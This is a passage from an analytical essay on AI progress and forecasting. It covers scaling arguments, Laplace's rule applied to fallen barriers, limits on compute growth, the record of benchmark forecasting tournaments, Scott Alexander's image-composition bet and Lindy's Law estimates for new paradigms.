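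In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suspected that one or two more breakthroughs would be necessary. He still wanted to push scaling as far as it would go, because it would be at least a key part of the final system and might be all of it. Marcus also lists him, however, among those who have given up on scaling.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is the most prominent defender of current methods. In February 2026 he told Patel that he still believed what he had written in a 2017 document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He had written that clever techniques matter little and that progress comes from a few ingredients, such as compute, plenty of good and varied data, long training and an objective that keeps working at larger scale. He counts both text prediction and reinforcement learning as such objectives. Amodei would therefore describe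 the reasoning models that solved ARC and the hardest competition problems as a result of scaling the same ingredients, whereas Chollet thought o3 contained the new idea he had been waiting for.

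## Forecasting from the pattern

Amodei's account of the past also supports a forecast. If the same few ingredients removed one obstacle after another, more of them should remove the rest. He made this argument in November 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. When he first heard experts explain why scaling would fail, he assumed they were right. They first said that networks could learn syntax but not meaning, and later that networks could write a sensible sentence but not a sensible paragraph. By 2024 the objections were that data would run out and that models couldn't reason. Each time, he said, either researchers found a way around the problem or scaling itself got past it.

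In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) concluded that "you should never bet against deep learning." One of his examples is the economist Bryan Caplan, who had never lost a public bet before. In January 2023, after GPT-3.5 got a D on his midterm exam, Caplan bet that no AI would get an A on his midterms by 2029. GPT-4 got an A two months later.

Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. Many claimed barriers have fallen.
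2. Scale was the main reason.
3. The barriers people claim today are of the same kind.
4. Scale will keep growing.
5. Today's barriers will therefore probably fall too.

Amodei told Fridman that "we have nothing but inductive inference" to suggest the next two years will resemble the last ten. Willison (2024) quotes him calling scaling laws "empirical regularities" that he would bet on without being certain.

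The claim about scale is too strong. None of the six barriers fell to scale alone, and credible estimates of compute's share of progress go as low as 40%. Amodei's wording avoids this problem, because "a way around" can be a new idea. But the argument then supports only the prediction that a rich and fast-growing field will solve its problems somehow. It gives no reason to think that a bigger version of today's models will be enough. It is also hard to refute, since one can always describe a surviving barrier as one that nobody has got around yet.

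### Counting the claims that were right

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how much confidence a run of successes justifies. Suppose every barrier has the same unknown chance p of falling and, before looking at any cases, all values of p seem equally likely. If k of n barriers have fallen, the chance that the next one will fall is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

If all six recorded barriers fell, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next one a 7/8, or 88%, chance of falling. If another six never fell and nobody recorded them, the chance is 7/14, or 50%. With eighteen such unrecorded barriers, it is 27%. They are easy to miss because writers keep repeating confident predictions that turned out wrong, while correct claims that machines can't do something attract little attention.

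The six cases in this history are even weaker evidence than that calculation suggests, because the history includes only barriers that fell. If someone picked six barriers at random, and each had probability p of falling, the chance that all six fell would be p⁶. That is 53% if p is 0.9 but under 2% if p is 0.5, so six falls would strongly favour a high p. But when the selection includes only fallen barriers, all six will have fallen whatever p is. The count is then no evidence about p, and Laplace's rule leaves the forecaster at the initial 50%.

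A list written in advance avoids this. Of eight abilities from Cremer's list, two had been fully achieved by 2026, four partly and one not at all, while one was too vague to judge. Laplace's rule puts the chance of success for the next ability at 33% if only full successes count and 78% if partial ones count too, so the estimate here depends more on how success is defined than on anything in the formula.

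The rule also doesn't predict when a barrier will fall, and one that still stands may fall next year or never. Bar-Hillel's barrier would still have counted as a failure of machine translation in 1980, 1990 and 2000.

### Barriers that differ in kind

Laplace's rule assumes that every barrier has the same chance of falling. Suppose instead that, of twenty claimed barriers, ten are easy, with a 90% chance of falling in any decade, and ten are hard, with a 10% chance. After a decade, about nine easy barriers and one hard one will have fallen, half the total. But the survivors are one easy barrier and nine hard ones, so their average chance of falling in the next decade is only 18%. A high rate of past falls can therefore be a sign that few easy barriers remain, unless people keep claiming new easy ones.

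In *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that neural-network researchers were told for decades what their systems could never do, and then proved the sceptics wrong. They think this experience taught the researchers to dismiss different kinds of warnings, such as the warning that no program can accurately predict who will commit a crime or do well in a job. Recognising objects and predicting people's lives are both "learning problems", but success at one is weak evidence that the other can be done.

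There is good reason to separate recognising images from predicting people's futures. A photograph of a cat contains the information needed to recognise a cat, but a job application doesn't contain information about the illness, bad manager or better offer that will decide how the applicant's next five years go. A larger model can't extract that information from the application either.

Their other distinctions are less secure. They point out that chess and Go have clear right answers, while a team of data scientists working on car loans struggled even to define what its program should predict. They also note that a single mistake can be disastrous in medicine or driving, so the last 10% of the work takes most of the effort. Both problems are real, but they may only slow progress. Sceptics have nearly always thought their own barrier was different in kind, as Bar-Hillel did about world knowledge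 and the designers of the Winograd schemas did about common sense. Such a claim deserves weight when the barrier involves something that more data or practice cannot supply.

### How long compute can keep growing

An analysis that The Decoder reported in 2024 found that GPT-4 used roughly 10,000 times as much training compute as GPT-2. If compute grows by a factor of g each year, another increase of that size takes

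ln 10,000 / ln g

years:

| Growth in compute per year | Years until a 10,000-fold increase |
|---|---|
| 5 times | 5.7 |
| 4 times | 6.6 |
| 3 times | 8.4 |
| 2 times | 13.3 |

The computation used in the largest training runs has recently grown about fivefold a year. In August 2024 Epoch AI examined whether fourfold annual growth could continue until 2030, given limits on electric power, chip production and data, and the "latency wall", a limit on training speed from unavoidable delays in the computation. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030. Reaching that from 10²⁶ operations in 2025 would require growth of about 4.6 times a year.

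Power is the most visible constraint. Epoch AI expects the largest training runs to draw between 4 and 16 gigawatts by 2030. According to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, if current trends continue, a leading machine in June 2030 would use 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts. That is as much power as nine nuclear reactors produce and more than any existing industrial site uses. Developers could split the training between several sites.

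So far the growth has continued. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for power in a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3 times a year, and that AI hardware gets about 40% more efficient each year. Together, these rates imply that computing capacity grows about 3.2 times a year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports a similar rate, with capacity doubling every seven months, or growing 3.3 times a year.

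Longer training runs seem to supply most of the difference between 3.3 and 5. Their length has grown about 1.4 times a year, and 3.3 × 1.4 is 4.6. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that the largest runs will last a full year by about 2029, with a range of 2026 to 2036, and that longer runs are unlikely. If runs stopped getting longer, growth would fall to around 3.3 times a year, and a 10,000-fold increase would take nearly eight years.

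Money may run short before power does. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. If spending tripled each year for three more years, it would reach $1.35 trillion in 2029. Investment in AI data centres and equipment was 1.4% of American GDP in early 2026, double its earlier share, and six more doublings would take it to 90%. Cheaper chips will help, but spending can't keep growing at this rate into the 2030s. OpenAI's plans imply a modest slowdown, with data-centre power growing about 2.5-fold a year until the end of 2027, down from threefold.

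Text is even scarcer. If model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, as Hoffmann and colleagues found, 10,000 times the compute requires 100 times the data. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so a model with 10,000 times its compute would need 1.5 quadrillion. Amodei estimated that the internet holds hundreds of trillions of words, many repetitive or written only to attract search engines. He expected companies to get around the shortage with model-generated text and reinforcement learning on reasoning. These methods have worked well where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics, but there is less evidence that they work elsewhere.

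The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* combines these limits into a pessimistic forecast that compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. The 5.7 years in the table would then stretch to between 17 and 23. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* describes the current trends as feasible until 2030, but lists several things that could break them, including a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy. It also lists the automation of AI research, which could speed up progress.

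A trend can also stop without reaching a physical limit. In June 2024, in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor gave two examples. Chip makers stopped raising clock speeds in the 2000s because doing so had become costly and other parts of the computer were the bottleneck. Airliners stopped getting faster in the 1970s because airlines cared more about fuel. Neither trend line showed that a stop was coming. Narayanan and Kapoor thought language models might have roughly a hundredfold of scaling left, or might "already be done". Later models have made the second possibility look wrong, but scaling could still stop suddenly, because developers' decision to keep building larger models depends on whether buyers want what those models can do.

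Progress would continue even if compute grew more slowly. If compute doubled each year while better methods tripled efficiency, effective compute would grow sixfold each year and increase 10,000-fold in about five years. But if many improvements help only at larger scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, efficiency gains would slow along with growth in compute.

### Early forecasts were too low

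Some numerical forecasts of AI progress are now old enough to check. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley researcher who had helped create the MATH benchmark, paid for a contest on Hypermind, a site where experienced forecasters compete. Contestants predicted the best scores on four benchmarks for June 2022 and the three following years, with $5,000 in prizes for each benchmark.

Forecasters predicted a score of 12.7% on MATH for June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On the MMLU exam questions they predicted 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of their probability distributions. Progress was somewhat faster than predicted on a video benchmark and somewhat slower on recognising adversarial images.

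A forecast's accuracy on one date is partly luck when a single publication can move the score by 43 points, as happened with MATH. Google published Minerva on 30 June 2022, the day the contest recorded the best score. One day earlier it was about 7%, and the same forecasters would have looked too optimistic.

But luck doesn't explain the whole miss. Hypermind's website limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express, so Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, for a forecast without that restriction. Minerva's 50.3% was around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for MATH scores in 2026, which means the group saw about a one-in-four chance that models would beat that score even four years later.

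In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* recounts, 169 people took part in a larger exercise. Some were superforecasters, people with a proven record of predicting world events, and others were experts in particular fields. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The participants had given these probabilities to what actually happened in AI:

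| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four outcomes are closely connected, because a better language model improves all of them. Anyone who underestimated language models in general would have missed every question, so the table is better evidence of one big mistake than of four separate ones. Treating the outcomes as independent would therefore understate the chance of the combination, putting it at about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 on the experts'.

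The tournament's forecasters didn't underestimate every technology. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals failed to beat a simple program that continued the existing trend. The median of many people's forecasts was much better than a typical individual's, but it didn't clearly beat the program either.

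### Later forecasts were closer

Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people made forecasts for the end of 2025. The table gives the median forecasts for five benchmarks and for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI:

| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
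| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, security competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software | 55%, or 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These forecasts were made about a year ahead, like the 2021 MATH forecast, so a shorter horizon can't explain the improvement. Most of the forecasters expected fast progress, but that doesn't seem to explain it either. Half of them thought machines would be able to do every human task by 2030, but those who expected this later predicted the benchmark results just as well.

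More likely, the forecasters in late 2024 had better information than those in 2021. In 2021 MATH was new, all scores on it were under 7%, and nobody had seen the effect of combining training on mathematical text with written reasoning at large scale. By the end of 2024 most benchmarks had a record of past scores, and reasoning models had just produced big jumps on several of them. People who answered the survey late could also see o3's results.

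Forecasters' reasoning also affected their accuracy. Their forecasts were furthest off on Cybench, where they were too low. Some forecasters ignored the trend and relied on a feeling that the test was hard, while others thought companies would avoid publishing alarming scores. Forecasts for SWE-bench were too high, as was Amodei's guess in his interview that models would probably reach 90% in another year.

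Steinhardt's own forecast shows that careful reasoning can improve predictions. In July 2022 he predicted the MATH and MMLU scores of June 2023 by listing possible improvements, such as larger models and more training on mathematics, and estimating the gain from each. The results fell near the middle of his predictions, at the 41st and 66th percentiles. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters were far off on MMLU again. Their median forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that just combining two published methods should give 74.2%.

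Forecasts of outcomes other than benchmark scores still have a mixed record. Revenue grew almost five-fold in a year, when many forecasters had assumed it would double or triple. About 0.6% of Americans named technology as the country's main problem, compared with a forecast of 2%. Forecasters could not have derived either figure from benchmark scores, even if they had predicted those scores perfectly.

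### The bet on image generators

In mid-2022 Scott Alexander made a bet with a reader known as Vitor about composition, a weakness of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2. The model could draw a raven, a key and a woman, but it often put the key in the wrong place or gave one object's features to another. Alexander expected larger models to fix this. Vitor replied that the system lacked an internal model of the world, and that truly solving the problem might be as hard as building a general AI.

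They agreed on five prompts for the best image generator of 1 June 2025:

- a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder that has a key in its mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- digital art of a child riding through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- a 3D image of an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick
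- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

The model would make ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the five prompts, at least one image was right in every detail.

Three months later he announced that he had already won, using images from Google's Imagen. The model wasn't allowed to draw people, so the images showed robots instead. Alexander judged three of the five scenes correct. Readers objected to the robots and found mistakes in the details. Edwin Chen, who runs the data-labelling company Surge AI, had his staff examine the images, and they decided that Imagen had not met the terms. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait. DALL-E 3, released in autumn 2023, also failed to meet the terms.

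In 2025 he tried the image generator that OpenAI had built into GPT-4o. This time Chen, by then the official judge, agreed that he had won.

The terms were generous. A model that got a scene right in one image out of fifteen would have about an even chance of producing at least one correct image in ten attempts. With those odds on every prompt, it would win the bet about half the time. So the result shows that a model could produce such scenes, but not that image generators had mastered composition.

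The cause of the improvement is also unclear. DALL-E 2 turned random noise into a picture step by step, whereas OpenAI describes GPT-4o's generator as part of the language model itself, producing an image in sequence much as it produces text. The method therefore changed, and OpenAI hasn't published how much compute the new one took. Alexander was right about the date, but he may not have been right that scale would be enough. Vitor could still argue that the newer system succeeded because it had something like the internal model he thought was missing.

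### Waiting for a new paradigm

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay, Alexander argues against the common view that a remaining barrier must be far from falling if the sceptics are right that it needs a new idea as important as the transformer.

He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted t years will typically last about t more. One way to derive it is to assume that the present is equally likely to be any point in the interval between one great idea and the next. If t years have passed since the last one, the chance that the next arrives within x more years is

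x / (t + x)

The transformer appeared nine years before the essay. With t = 9, the formula gives:

| Years from 2026 | Chance that a comparable idea has arrived |
|---|---|
| 3 | 25% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 27 | 75% |
| 81 | 90% |

Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, so t is 16 for an idea of that importance, and the chance of another one reaches 25% after about five years. He points out that people who expect language models to be enough give a similar timeline of roughly three to five years. So even if a new paradigm is needed, that is no reason to stop worrying about the near future.

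The 25% figure doesn't depend much on the exact formula. If such ideas arrived at random, once every nine years on average, the chance of one within three years would be 28%. The two models differ much more for long waits. The chance that nothing comparable arrives for 27 years is 25% under Lindy's Law but only 5% under random arrivals. Alexander focuses on short waits, which are enough for his point about risk, but a forecast should include the long ones too.

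The choice of landmarks has a larger effect. His list also includes chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and chain of thought in 2024. The chance of a comparable idea takes eight months to reach 25% if we count from 2024, but almost 20 years if we count from the multi-layer perceptron, which he dates to 1967. The forecast therefore depends on which past idea the missing one resembles, and nobody knows that.

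The next great idea may also fail to remove the barrier in question. If there is an even chance that it succeeds, the 25% falls to about 12%. A new method also needs time to mature. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, though Alexander argues that companies spent most of that time building up compute, which they now have.

He adds that companies have little reason to pursue a new paradigm while the current one keeps improving. If scaling stalled, he expects a few months of confusion while they tried the ideas they already had, after which progress would resume from where it stopped. Reasoning models fit this account fairly well, but the earlier history of neural networks fits it badly, since backpropagation was working in the 1980s and AlexNet came more than twenty years later. Another wait that long is less likely now that the field is far larger and better funded, but it is still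 possible.

### What a forecaster can infer

Past successes alone justify only a modest increase in the probability that a particular barrier will fall. Evidence about the barrier itself matters more. The chances are good if larger models in the same family do steadily better, a model already succeeds in some of its attempts, and a program can recognise those successes. Minerva met all three conditions in 2022, when, for most MATH problems, at least one of its many attempts was right. The chances are worse if performance hardly changes with model size, or if the information a system would need doesn't exist in any data or simulator.

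Dates are harder to forecast. When a benchmark has a few years of results and scores are well above zero, extending the trend by a year works about as well as any other method, provided the forecaster allows for jumps. Scores near zero give almost no information about timing. The six fallen barriers took from under one year to 65 years to fall, and that range is too optimistic as a guide because it excludes barriers that still stand. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of researchers, observed that individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, while long-run progress in many technologies is remarkably regular. A forecast about a broad average of abilities should therefore be more reliable than one about a single barrier.

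The hardest part to predict is which method will overcome a barrier. Steinhardt identified most of the sources of improvement on MATH a year in advance, because researchers had already published them, but he forgot that larger models would also train on more data. Over longer periods, experts have usually named the wrong remedy. The safest guess is that the successful method will learn from data or practice and improve with more compute, though it may not exist yet.
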